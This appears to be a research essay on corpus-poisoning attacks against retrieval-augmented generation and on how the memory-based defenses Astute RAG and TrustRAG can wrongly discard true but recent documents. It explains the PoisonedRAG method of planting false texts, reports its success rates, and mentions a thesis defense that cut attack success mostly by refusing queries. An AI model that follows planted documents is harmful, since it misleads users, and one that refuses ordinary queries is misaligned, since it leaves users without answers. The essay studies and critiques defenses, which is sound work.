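# Hidden clean-accuracy costs in evaluations of poisoning-robust retrieval-augmented generation

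## How does a poisoned document mislead a retrieval system, and what does clean accuracy measure?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Bing, Perplexity and the AI Overviews in Google Search all use some form of it. Without documents, a language model can answer only from its weights, which stop changing when training ends. Researchers call what a model can answer this way its parametric knowledge, internal knowledge or prior; a plainer name is the model's memory. Retrieved documents supply information that this memory lacks or that has changed since training.

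A RAG system has three parts: a knowledge database, a retriever and a language model (Zou, Geng and colleagues, *PoisonedRAG*, 2024). On 1 September 2026 John Ternus took over from Tim Cook as chief executive of Apple, according to ABC News' *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (2026). Suppose that a month later somebody asks an assistant who runs Apple, and that the assistant's model finished training in the spring, so it learned that the answer is Tim Cook. The retriever turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects, and compares it with the embeddings of all the texts in the collection. It returns the k texts that score highest, called the top-k documents. Zou and colleagues use k = 5 by default, and one of their collections holds 2,681,468 texts. The system then puts the question and the five texts into one prompt,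 and the model writes its answer from them. If the ABC News story is among the five, the answer should be Ternus, even though the model has not been retrained.

### Corpus poisoning

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) depends on the quality of its document collection. Corpus poisoning inserts false documents into that collection so that the retriever returns them and the answer changes. Most later work builds on PoisonedRAG, from February 2024. *Architecture Matters* (2026), a comparison of RAG designs under attack, credits it as the first systematic attack of this kind.

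The attacker in PoisonedRAG picks a target question and a wrong answer, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". The attacker cannot read the collection or query the language model, and in the harder of two settings also knows nothing about the retriever. The attacker can only add text, by editing Wikipedia, putting up a fake news page, or acting as an insider with access to a company's files. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A planted document changes the answer when the retriever ranks it among the top k and the model takes its answer from it.

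The main experiment used 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public question sets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO), with five false texts per question planted in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the harder setting. Before the attack, it had answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly.

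Those percentages depend on the test conditions. With five planted texts and a top-k of five, nearly everything the model saw was false, and the attack succeeded less often once the retriever returned more documents than the attacker had planted. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) reran the attack with a language model judging the answers and measured a 62% success rate on Natural Questions. The rate dropped to 11% when they added more correct texts to the collection. Success also depends on the model. *Architecture Matters* cites Zhang and colleagues' finding that systems built on Claude, Anthropic's model, resisted markedly better than others.

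Other results favor the attacker. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) reports that in 91 of 92 successful cases, at least one planted passage was enough by itself. The survey *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes later attacks that need only one coherent document. So the 2024 figure does not hold for every RAG system, but an attacker can succeed with very little text.

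A defense that takes a vote among the retrieved documents will fail if false documents outnumber true ones. A memory-based defense judges documents partly by whether they agree with the model's memory, which the attacker cannot reach. Two early and much-used examples are *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), built mainly for noisy web search, and *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), built against deliberate poisoning. Both have the model write down what it already knows about the question and compare the documents with what it wrote.

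### Three scores

Attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. It is the field's headline metric, but a poor defense can reduce it to zero because a refusal to answer also counts as a failed attack. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis on a question-answering system for building regulations, a defense at the retrieval stage reduced attack success to 2.3% while the system still answered every query and got 85.7% of the poisoned ones right. With all the defensive layers on, attack success fell to zero, but the system answered only 20% of the queries and got 16.7% right. The layer at the answer-writing stage met the thesis's target mostly by refusing, which lowered clean accuracy by 58 to 74 points.

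Clean accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly when nobody has poisoned the collection. It shows how much a defense harms normal performance. Zhou and colleagues define the goal as making attack success as low as possible while keeping accuracy above a set minimum, and they explicitly warn against defending a model by having it reject queries.

No-retrieval accuracy gets less attention. It is the share of questions the model answers correctly from memory alone, and without it nobody can interpret a clean score. Take the results that Zhou and colleagues report for GPT-4o on Natural Questions, with one planted document per question:

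| System | No poison: correct | PoisonedRAG: correct | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no retrieval | 76% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Plain RAG | 76% | 56% | 39% |
| Astute RAG | 81% | 82% | 6% |
| TrustRAG | 84% | 83% | 4% |

Both defenses appear to maintain or improve clean accuracy, but this is weak evidence that they let useful documents through, because the model alone scores as high as plain RAG on these questions. A defense that discarded every document would also show no loss of clean accuracy against plain RAG, and it would be immune to poisoning.

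The results differ when the model knows fewer of the answers. On HotpotQA, the same paper reports that the small Llama 3.1 8B scores 38% without retrieval and 71% with plain RAG, a gain of 33 points. Astute RAG scores 65%, six points below the undefended system, and TrustRAG scores 74%. A loss caused by a defense can therefore show up in clean accuracy, provided retrieval helps on the questions tested.

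### Memory against document

How much room there is depends on how the questions divide into four groups, based on whether the model's memory is right and whether the retrieved documents are right.

| | Documents right | Documents wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory right | Both sources agree on the truth, and a check against memory does no harm (45.4%) | Memory-right conflict: the check can expose a false document (9.1%) |
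| Memory wrong | Document-right conflict: the check counts against a true document (10.1%) | Neither source has the answer (35.4%) |

The percentages are calculated from figures in Astute RAG. Wang and colleagues sampled about 1,000 questions from four sets, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten Google Search results for each, and found that its answers with and without the documents conflicted on 19.2% of them. Memory was right in 47.4% of the conflicts and the documents in 52.6%, or 9.1% and 10.1% of all questions. The model scored 54.5% without retrieval, so both sources were right on 45.4% of questions (54.5% minus 9.1%). Its 55.5% score with plain RAG, minus 10.1%, gives the same figure. Both sources were wrong on the remaining 35.4%.

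"Documents wrong" here means that the model answered wrongly when given the documents. Often the search results were just irrelevant, since roughly 70% of the passages did not directly contain the true answer. These proportions are for a 2024 model using ordinary web search, with no attacker. Poisoning moves questions from the left-hand column to the right.

A planted page claims that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. The model's memory has Sam Altman, so the check rejects the page and the user gets the right answer. This is a memory-right conflict, the case the defenses are designed for. Now a genuine page reports that John Ternus runs Apple, and the model's memory has Tim Cook. A check that looks only at agreement with memory can't distinguish this page from the planted one, because both contradict the model's memory of who runs a company. If the check rejects the genuine page too, the user gets last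 year's answer even though the system had retrieved this year's. Losing a genuine document in this way, or the correct answer it supports, is a false rejection.

In the bottom right cell, a defense can block the attack and still answer wrongly. Suppose the planted page names a third person as head of Apple, and a memory-based defense discards the page and answers "Tim Cook". Attack success goes down because the attacker did not get the chosen answer, but only accuracy under attack shows that the user's answer is still wrong.

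Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that a defense cannot tell a poisoned page from a correction by how strongly the page disagrees with the model's memory. They prove that a signal which behaves the same way whichever source is right cannot improve on a rule that ignores it. They also test AdaCAD, which gives documents more weight the further they shift the model's prediction of the next word. With Llama 3.1 8B, on questions where the supplied context was wrong, the average weight was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, a difference well within the noise.

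That result may not hold for Astute RAG or TrustRAG, which use more than the size of a disagreement, such as whether several documents support one another. Wang and colleagues report that Astute RAG chose the correct answer in about 80% of conflicts, far better than a coin toss. But this figure pools both kinds of conflict, so a method could reach it by doing very well when memory is right and much worse when the documents are right.

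Pham and Tran's benchmark, GRACE, separates right from wrong documents by keeping a question fixed and swapping only the context, a set of linked facts from Wikidata, between a right version and a wrong one. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. With a Qwen model from 2026, methods that follow the context or leave the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 on right contexts and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones. Astute RAG avoided such low scores on wrong contexts but scored only 40 on right ones. Because the contexts are facts from a knowledge graph rather than web pages, the size of the gap may not carry over to a search engine, but its direction matches the prediction in the four-way table.

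They also put into a formula why averages mislead. If π is the share of contexts that are right, then any method whose rule is fixed in advance scores

S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0),

where S(1) is its score when every context is right and S(0) its score when every context is wrong. The overall score is a straight line between the two ends, and where a method lands on it depends on the mix of the test set as much as on the method. The same holds one level down. Among questions with right documents, a defense's clean accuracy is an average over those where memory agrees and those where memory is wrong, weighted by how many of each the test set contains.

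A model that lacks the right answer may have no answer, which leaves little for a document to contradict, or it may hold a definite answer that is out of date. In the GRACE tests, the Qwen model without documents was right on 43.4% of questions and wrong on 44.6%, and gave no answer on the remaining 12% or so. Designers of memory-based defenses should worry about the definite wrong answers, which arise when facts change after training. The 33-point gap on HotpotQA may come largely from questions the model had no answer to.

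Whether a published clean score reflects false rejections depends on what the test set contains. The 2024 practice continues in *TRIS* (September 2026), a defense that takes 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, the datasets that Zou and colleagues used. The question for Astute RAG, TrustRAG and later defenses is whether their clean test sets include enough conflicts where the document is right and the model's memory is wrong to reveal the harm a memory check can do.

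## How do Astute RAG and TrustRAG check a document against the model's memory?

Astute RAG and TrustRAG handle conflicts between a document and the model's memory differently, which affects what happens when the document is right and the memory is wrong. Astute RAG keeps both versions and has the model choose between them at the end. TrustRAG discards documents along the way, and its prompts list conflict as one reason to do so. Neither method trains the model. Apart from an initial filter in TrustRAG, each is a short series of prompts. Both papers include their prompts, so a reader can trace how each instruction would treat a true document that contradicts the model's memory.

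### Astute RAG

In Astute RAG, Wang and colleagues use the model's memory to supply facts that the search missed and to confirm or contradict what the search found. The method takes a question q, a list of retrieved passages, a language model M, a cap on the number of passages the model may write from memory, and a number of rounds t.

1. The model writes passages from memory, up to the cap. The prompt asks for accurate and relevant information, and for an explicit "I don't know" where the information is unclear or uncertain. The model may write fewer passages than the cap, or none.
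2. The program joins these passages to the retrieved ones and labels each as memory or external retrieval.
3. The model sorts the joined list. Passages that agree go into one group with one summary, passages that conflict go into separate groups, and irrelevant material drops out. Each summary carries its source label and the numbers of the original documents.
4. For every group, the model proposes an answer and gives it a confidence score.
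5. The model picks the answer that it judges most accurate and best supported.

By default the cap is one passage and t is 1. Steps 3 to 5 then happen inside a single prompt, so the whole method takes two calls to the model. With more rounds, the model repeats the sorting before it answers. Leaving out the source labels, each extra round computes

D_{j+1} = M(p_con, q, D_0, D_j),

where p_con is the sorting prompt, D_0 the joined list from step 2 and D_j the latest set of summaries. D_0 goes into every round, so a passage that the model overlooked once is still in front of it the next time. Zhou and colleagues describe Astute RAG as "multi-round refinement" and count three calls for it in their runtime comparison. The algorithm makes three calls at t = 2, so they may not have compared TrustRAG with the default version.

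No step in this procedure removes a passage because it disagrees with memory. The prompt asks the model to separate conflicting documents so that each "captures the unique perspective or data", and irrelevance is the only reason for exclusion. A short, true update is clearly relevant, so it should reach the final choice intact. Wang and colleagues argue that this protection also matters for accuracy. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Astute RAG scored 59.2%, against 57.9% for a simpler baseline that only filtered out irrelevant text from both memory and retrieval.

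Step 4 can go wrong because the model bases its confidence on "the credibility and agreement of the information", and a document can agree with the memory passage. In one of the paper's two worked examples, the question is who won the Oscar for best actor when *Titanic* was nominated. The memory passage names Jack Nicholson, one retrieved document supports it, and the model gives that answer 100% confidence because memory and "a reliable external source" are consistent. The reasoning is sound in this example, but a memory passage and an old web page can also agree because both date from before a change, and then their agreement is no evidence about the present.

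In the other worked example, the model accepts an answer that contradicts its memory. Asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, it writes a memory passage that names Zachary Levi. Four retrieved documents name Jason Lee. The model puts Levi in a separate group with some retrieved support, gives Lee 95% confidence and Levi 25%, and notes that its memory conflicts with external sources. So Astute RAG does not simply favor memory. This was a favorable case, however, because four documents agreed on the right answer and the actor had never changed, so no older pages correctly named somebody else.

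Wang and colleagues also used a second language model to judge the intermediate steps. It rated the grouping correct in 98.2% of cases and the confidence scores correct in 95.0%, based on whether the groups matched the input and whether the scores matched the support in each group. According to the judge's instructions, getting both right does not guarantee a correct answer. For example, if the model separates documents that name John Ternus from documents that name Tim Cook, and gives Cook the higher score because more passages support him, the judge could pass both steps even if Cook is the wrong answer.

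Removing the source labels lowered overall accuracy with Gemini only from 59.2% to 58.6%. The prompts include no guidance on which source deserves more trust, and they do not ask for dates. A model can still use a date if the passage contains one. In the paper's tests, however, each passage is only the paragraph of a web page that matches the search snippet, and the date on a news page is often elsewhere.

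### TrustRAG's filter

TrustRAG is designed to defend against an attacker who plants several false documents per question, perhaps more than the genuine ones. Zhou and colleagues observe that such documents resemble one another. In PoisonedRAG, a language model writes all the false texts for a question at different randomness settings, so their embeddings lie close together, while genuine passages on the same subject are more spread out.

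The first stage uses this to filter documents. A small model, SimCSE, computes an embedding for every retrieved document. K-means clustering then divides the documents into two groups by finding two center points and assigning each document to the nearer one. In the version they presented at an AAAI workshop in 2026, Zhou and colleagues say they use two groups because more would split the genuine documents into artificial subgroups, which the program would need extra rules to merge.

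Clustering alone discards too much, because K-means returns two groups even when no documents are planted, and a single planted document usually lands among genuine ones. The filter therefore also compares wording using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed, and divides its length by that of the texts. Pairs of planted documents score differently from genuine pairs, and a planted document paired with a genuine one scores low. If the members of a group share little wording, the filter keeps the whole group, and the second stage has to deal with any planted document in it.

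TrustRAG's thresholds are 0.85 for cosine similarity, which measures how close two embeddings are, and 0.25 for ROUGE-L, in both the 2025 paper and the 2026 version. The later version adds a grid search over cosine thresholds of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 and ROUGE-L thresholds of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. Across these settings, the detection score changed by at most 1.3% and the share of clean documents kept by at most 1.8%. Zhou and colleagues describe the rule in words, without pseudocode, so anyone who reimplements TrustRAG has to decide how the two thresholds combine. A replication should report the thresholds it uses, even though small changes made little difference on the original data.

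The premise that genuine passages are spread out is reasonable for an encyclopedia. The document collections for Natural Questions and HotpotQA come from Wikipedia, where two passages seldom report the same event in the same words. News is different. Many outlets reprint one agency report, and even independent stories about an appointment contain the same names, job title and date. Take two sentences that could report the change at Apple described earlier:

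- "John Ternus took over from Tim Cook as chief executive of Apple on 1 September."
- "John Ternus became Apple's chief executive on 1 September, succeeding Tim Cook."

The longest sequence the two sentences share is "John Ternus chief executive on 1 September", which is seven words. The sentences have 15 and 12 words, so ROUGE-L in its usual form is 2 × 7 / (15 + 12) = 0.52, about twice the threshold. This does not prove that TrustRAG would discard such stories, because full passages would overlap less and their embeddings would also have to be close. Still, several honest reports of one event can have the same pattern as a planted batch.

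A false alarm can do serious harm here because the filter can remove every document. When all five planted documents were aimed at the same question from Natural Questions, the filter scored 97.5 on F1, which combines how many planted documents it caught with how many of its removals were correct. To score that high, it must have removed every document for most questions, leaving the model with only its memory. That is the right outcome when every document is poisoned, but it would be the worst one if the five documents were genuine accounts of this month's news, which the model's memory probably doesn't cover.

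### TrustRAG's memory stage

In the second stage, the model writes one passage of fewer than 50 words from memory and is again told to state "I don't know" if the information is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues allow only one passage because, in their preliminary experiments, several could lead to invented or incorrect content. The model then consolidates this passage and the documents that survived the filter into a single text. In the last call, it receives that text labeled "External information" and the original memory passage labeled "Your own knowledge", and writes the answer.

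The consolidation prompt lists documents to exclude, starting with those that "contain specific answers without context" or appear to instruct the system how to answer. This describes PoisonedRAG texts fairly well, since the attacker tries to state the wrong answer as directly as possible. It also describes many honest updates. A line in a company directory that reads "Apple Inc. Chief executive: John Ternus" gives a specific answer and no context, as do headlines, stock-exchange notices, table rows and the first sentence of a revised encyclopedia entry. Long articles are more likely to avoid exclusion, but they tend to appear later than short notices.

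The next category is documents with text that resembles manipulative instructions. This is not a problem for most updates, but it can be for administrative ones. A letter to suppliers might ordinarily say "Please amend your records to show John Ternus as chief executive," and a cautious model could mistake that for an attempt to dictate an answer.

The third entry matters most when a fact has changed, because it instructs the model to exclude "irrelevant or conflicting documents" and prioritize the most consistent ones. The memory passage is among the documents compared, so a true report that contradicts it meets the criterion for exclusion. The report survives only if the model treats the new value as consistent and the old value as the outlier. That depends on how many documents give each value, and the first reports of a change are outnumbered by documents that give the old one.

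A further instruction asks the model to focus on documents that provide factual context and "support the answer", but there is no established answer at this point. The memory passage, which the model wrote in direct response to the question, most resembles one, so a model that reads the instruction literally could keep whatever supports that passage. Only testing can show how often models do this.

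If the new value gets through all of this, it reaches a final prompt, which includes a warning that the external information "may not be trustworthy" and an instruction to judge its reliability. The prompt has no matching warning that the model's own knowledge may be out of date. Zhou and colleagues describe the last step of their 2026 version as a choice between internal knowledge and the consolidated external text, "but not both". When the document is right and the model's memory is wrong, the model therefore makes this choice with a warning about only the correct source.

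The first stage is designed to let a lone planted document through, so the comparison with memory is the main defense against it. When Zhou and colleagues left out the memory passage in tests with Llama 3.1 8B, attack success on Natural Questions with one planted document among five rose from 9% to 34%.

### What the published outputs show

Two transcripts in the 2025 paper show the second stage. In one, the question is where the Sharks, an ice hockey team, play in San José. A planted document claims that they have started playing at Levi's Stadium, while a genuine document and the memory passage both give the SAP Center. The model excludes the planted document because Levi's Stadium "is not the correct home stadium". It judges whether the claim is true by comparing it with memory and with the document that agrees with memory. If the team had really moved the month before, the model could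 have excluded an honest report of the move for the same reason.

Another genuine passage in the transcript reports that the Sharks spent their first two seasons at the Cow Palace. The model correctly sets it aside as historical information that does not answer a question about the current stadium. So the model did separate past from present, at least when the passage plainly described the past and the memory passage already held the current value. On a changed-fact question, the memory passage holds the outdated value instead.

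The other transcript concerns the number of seasons of the television series *The O.C.* The filter removes two planted documents. The three that remain are irrelevant (two are about pepper spray), so consolidation excludes them all, and the "consolidated information" is just the memory passage repeated word for word. The final prompt presents this text as external information. The model compares it with its own knowledge and writes that their consistency "further supports its reliability". Its answer, four seasons, is correct, but it counted the same text twice, once as memory and once as an outside source. After a fact changes in the real world, the outdated value could be counted twice in the same way whenever the earlier steps had removed every document with the new one.

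### A changed fact, traced through both methods

The trace below is an illustration based on the prompts and published descriptions, not output from running either system. A particular model might do better or worse at any step.

As before, somebody asks in October 2026 who runs Apple, and the model's memory has Tim Cook. Three of the five retrieved documents give the new value:

- an agency story, which contains the first of the two sentences above;
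- a newspaper story based on the agency's text, which contains the second;
- a directory entry with the single line "Apple Inc. Chief executive: John Ternus".

The other two, an old profile of Cook and an old report of a product launch, call him Apple's chief executive.

In Astute RAG, five steps follow.

| Step | What happens | Can the new value be lost here? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory passage | The model writes that Tim Cook runs Apple. | No, but the old value gains a passage. |
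| Merging | The program lists six passages, five with the label "external" and one with the label "memory". | No. |
| Grouping | The Ternus group holds the two stories and the directory entry. The Cook group holds the two old pages and the memory passage. | Yes, if the model files a story that names both men under Cook, or drops the directory entry as a fragment. |
| Confidence scores | Each group has three passages. Only the Cook group has support from memory as well as from the web. | Yes, if the model counts that agreement as independent confirmation. |
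| Final choice | The model picks the best-supported answer. | Yes, if the scores favored Cook. |

TrustRAG has more exits.

| Step | What happens | Can the new value be lost here? |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering and word overlap | The agency story and the newspaper story are near copies and fall into one tight group. | Yes, both stories go if they exceed the thresholds. |
| Memory passage | The model writes, in under 50 words, that Tim Cook runs Apple. | No, but the old value gains a passage. |
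| Exclusion of bare answers | The directory entry gives a name and no context. | Yes, the entry probably goes. |
| Exclusion of conflicts | If the two stories passed the filter, they face the two old pages and the memory passage, two against three. | Yes, if the model treats Cook as the consistent answer. |
| Final assessment | Any text that still names Ternus arrives as possibly untrustworthy information and contradicts the model's own knowledge. | Yes. |

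In Astute RAG, the memory passage turns a majority of three documents out of five into a tie. In TrustRAG, the rule about bare answers turns the same majority into a minority, even if the filter discards nothing. The two methods also differ in whether the model can correct an earlier mistake. By default, Astute RAG keeps the original passages in the prompt where the model makes its choice, so the model can go back to them. TrustRAG's final prompt contains only the consolidated text and the memory passage, so the model cannot recover a document that an earlier step removed.

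The two old pages cause much of the problem. If two irrelevant documents replaced them, Astute RAG would have three passages supporting Ternus and one supporting Cook, close to the proportions in the Jason Lee example, and would probably answer Ternus. TrustRAG would have two stories against one memory passage if the stories passed the filter. If they did not, only the directory entry would name Ternus, and the rule about bare answers would still apply to it.

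A capable model may do better than the counts suggest, because the agency story reports that Ternus took over from Cook on a given date. That explains why older pages and the model's own memory name Cook, so a model that reads for meaning has no real conflict left to resolve. The directory entry offers no such explanation, and neither does any other source that simply replaces the old value with the new one. Whether an update mentions what it replaces may therefore matter as much as how many documents contain it.

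### The "I don't know" instruction

Both methods guard against a wrong memory by telling the model to write "I don't know" when it has nothing reliable to offer. When it does, no memory passage opposes the documents, and much of the danger in the trace disappears. The instruction has a visible effect. With a cap of one memory passage, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an average of 0.69 passages per question in Wang and colleagues' tests, so it wrote none for about 31% of the questions.

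Claude wrote a memory passage for 69% of these questions but answered only 54.5% correctly without retrieval. So for at least 14.5% of the questions, about one in seven, it wrote a passage even though its answer from memory was marked wrong. This estimate is rough, because the scoring looked for exact strings and could mark a correct answer wrong, and some passages may have been too vague to do harm. But in 2024 Claude clearly did not say "I don't know" every time it lacked the answer, and ordinary errors are the easier kind to catch.

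An outdated fact is harder because the model has no reason to doubt it. Uncertainty tends to come from thin or contradictory training data. An enormous number of texts name Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive, and those that name his predecessor, Steve Jobs, are about an earlier period, so they don't conflict. A model that rates its certainty by how consistently it learned a fact would be highly certain of this one, so it would write the passage and state the fact firmly. A model could in principle reason that executives change jobs and that time has passed since its training, but neither method's prompts include the current date or an instruction to consider this.

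Better models may make this problem worse for changed facts, even as they improve other answers. Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG with Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters and report that larger models answer more accurately, with greater confidence and more informative internal knowledge. They also state that a model can rely on its internal knowledge alone when it is highly confident in that knowledge and outside information proves unreliable. This rule works against a planted document, but when a fact has changed, the model is just as confident in the wrong answer.

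These defenses would therefore perform best on a clean test made mostly of questions about obscure people or specialist subjects, for which the model will often write no memory passage.

### Defenses without a memory passage

Both papers also include RobustRAG and InstructRAG as baselines, and neither defense has the model write down its memory for comparison. RobustRAG has the model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately, then combines the answers. Both teams tested the variant that combines them by comparing their keywords. InstructRAG has the model explain how the information in the passages leads to its answer, so that it has to work out which passages help and which are noise. Its developers also offer a trained version, but Wang and colleagues used only prompts in their comparison.

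In the Apple example, RobustRAG would collect three answers of "John Ternus" and two of "Tim Cook", and Ternus would win because the method doesn't count a separate answer from the model's memory. InstructRAG would have no fixed tally, but the model would explain an answer from the five passages, with no sixth passage written from memory. Memory could still affect the answer in both methods, since the model may fill the gap with what it learned in training when a passage is irrelevant, and may lean towards a familiar name when it weighs the passages. But neither method has a step that compares the documents with memory and can count disagreement against the documents.

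This makes them vulnerable to attack, because nothing outside the passages can correct a wrong majority. An attacker who plants three of the five documents beats RobustRAG through the same majority count that let Ternus win.

A defense without a memory check can also lower clean accuracy. In the TrustRAG paper, RobustRAG scores 45% on clean Natural Questions with GPT-4o, compared with 76% for plain RAG. Splitting the evidence into separate passages can lead to wrong answers for reasons unrelated to outdated memory. With Llama 3.1 8B, RobustRAG also needs 11 model calls per question and nearly twelve times the running time of plain RAG, while TrustRAG's second stage needs three calls and just over twice the time.

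*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes Astute RAG as a method that uses the model's memory and clustering to combine documents and filter out outliers or misinformation. The paper's own later system, MADAM-RAG, tries to protect minority evidence directly. It gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. The copies then debate over several rounds, and an aggregator summarizes the discussion after each round. The paper's example is a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth, where one document refers to the computer scientist of that name and the rest concern the basketball player. A method that reads all the documents together can miss the lone one, but in MADAM-RAG one copy of the model represents it throughout the debate.

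The first report of a changed fact is in the same position as that lone document. MADAM-RAG would at least consider the report, but its aggregator is still a language model with the same outdated memory, and it has to distinguish a second valid answer from a planted error. MADAM-RAG is designed to present several answers when a question is ambiguous, but a question like "Who runs Apple?" has only one current answer, which the aggregator could still discard.

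## Which questions did Astute RAG and TrustRAG use to measure clean accuracy?

The published tests of the two defenses use ten public question sets, none of which consists of questions about facts that changed after a model's training ended. Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG on Natural Questions (NQ), HotpotQA and MS-MARCO in their main tables, and on RedditQA and RAMDocs in two further tests. Wang and colleagues tested Astute RAG on NQ, TriviaQA, BioASQ, PopQA, ASQA and RGB.

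TrustRAG and Astute RAG both used models from 2024. TrustRAG's main table covers Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o. Astute RAG's covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large and Mistral Nemo. Newer models probably know more of the answers, since most of these questions had already been on the web for years by 2024.

### How old the questions are

| Question set | Published | What it contains | Defense |
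|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 2015 | Biomedical questions | Astute RAG |
| TriviaQA | 2017 | Trivia questions | Astute RAG |
| HotpotQA | 2018 | Questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article | TrustRAG |
| MS-MARCO | 2016, revised 2018 | Queries that people typed into Bing | TrustRAG |
| NQ | 2019 | Queries that people typed into Google | Both |
| ASQA | 2022 | Ambiguous questions that call for a long answer | Astute RAG |
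| PopQA | 2023 | Questions about little-known people, places and works | Astute RAG |
| RGB, noise subset | 2024 | Questions with passages that lack the answer | Astute RAG |
| RedditQA | 2024 | Questions with Reddit posts that contain factual errors | TrustRAG |
| RAMDocs | 2025 | Ambiguous questions with genuine, altered and irrelevant documents | TrustRAG |

*How often do Answers Change?* (2026) lists TriviaQA and NQ among the early benchmarks that assume static answers. However, *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) classifies 18% of NQ and 6% of TriviaQA as mutable, meaning the answer can change over time, with an average of 10% over six question sets. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports a lower share for TriviaQA, 2.22%, but more than 10% for each of the other sets it covers.

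NQ happens to contain questions whose answers have changed since 2019, but they don't work as tests of a memory check because the documents or the expected answers are as old as the questions.

The problem with TrustRAG's evaluation is its documents, because the collections that normally accompany these question sets are frozen. *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (2019) describes the usual ones, which are a Wikipedia snapshot from October 2017 for HotpotQA and one from 20 December 2018 for the version of NQ in which a system has to find the page itself. If TrustRAG used collections of about that age, every document was several years older than the end of each model's training, so none could correct a model's outdated knowledge. Where a fact had changed, the model's memory was probably the newer source.

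Wang and colleagues avoided this by retrieving from the web with Google Search, so some of their passages could have been newer than the model. But they kept each question set's original answers, the gold answers, instead of annotating new ones from the search results. An outdated gold answer can make a correct reply look wrong, as *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* points out. It can also make a defense look right when it rejects a true document. Suppose NQ included the question of who runs Apple, with "Tim Cook" as the gold answer. If somebody ran the test today, a plain RAG system that found the September news and answered "John Ternus" would be marked wrong. A defense that discarded the news and answered "Tim Cook" would be marked correct, which would raise its clean accuracy.

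Even a change in a source's wording can affect whether an answer is marked correct. The 2019 paper gives an example from another question set, SQuAD, which asks where Kenya ranks on a corruption index. The gold answer is "low", because the Wikipedia article once said that Kenya ranks low on the index. A later version says that Kenya has a high degree of corruption according to the same index. The two sentences mean the same thing, but a system that read the later one would answer "high" and be marked wrong.

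*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* recommends filtering out mutable questions or maintaining a live benchmark. Filtering gives a fairer test of what a model knows, but it would be a mistake when testing a memory-based defense because it removes the questions on which updated information could contradict the model's memory. Question sets with current answers, such as RealTimeQA and FreshQA, existed before Astute RAG and TrustRAG, but neither team used them.

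### The clean scores for TrustRAG and Astute RAG

Zhou and colleagues ran both defenses on the same questions. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with no poisoned documents. The last two columns are differences in percentage points.

| Question set and model | No retrieval | Plain RAG | Astute RAG | TrustRAG | Plain RAG minus no retrieval | Astute RAG minus plain RAG |
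|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Mistral Nemo | 57 | 78 | 76 | 78 | +21 | −2 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 71 | 65 | 74 | +33 | −6 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 64 | 82 | 80 | 84 | +18 | −2 |
| MS-MARCO, Mistral Nemo | 70 | 82 | 84 | 82 | +12 | +2 |
| MS-MARCO, Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 79 | 83 | 85 | +4 | +4 |
| MS-MARCO, GPT-4o | 80 | 81 | 85 | 89 | +1 | +4 |
| NQ, Mistral Nemo | 70 | 69 | 72 | 69 | −1 | +3 |
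| NQ, Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 71 | 75 | 82 | +1 | +4 |
| NQ, GPT-4o | 76 | 76 | 81 | 84 | 0 | +5 |

On NQ, retrieval doesn't improve accuracy for any of the three models, so these questions can hardly show whether a defense discards useful documents. On HotpotQA, retrieval adds 18 to 33 points, and Astute RAG scores 2 to 6 points below plain RAG with every model. On the other two sets, it scores 2 to 5 points above plain RAG. The largest loss is with Llama, which also gains the most from retrieval. This is what we would expect if checking documents against the model's memory lowers accuracy only when the model doesn't know the answers.

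I wouldn't rely on it too heavily, though, because each point represents one question. The three models were also tested on the same 100 or so questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate tests would be.

Noise of this size appears elsewhere in the same paper, where TrustRAG scores 82% on NQ with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and only 76% with the 70-billion-parameter one. In the detailed Llama results, Astute RAG's row for MS-MARCO is identical to InstructRAG's row for HotpotQA at every poisoning level, so one of them is probably a copying error. Without the doubtful 83, Astute RAG's gains still range from 2 to 5 points. MS-MARCO with Mistral Nemo fits the pattern poorly, since retrieval adds 12 points there and Astute RAG gains 2.

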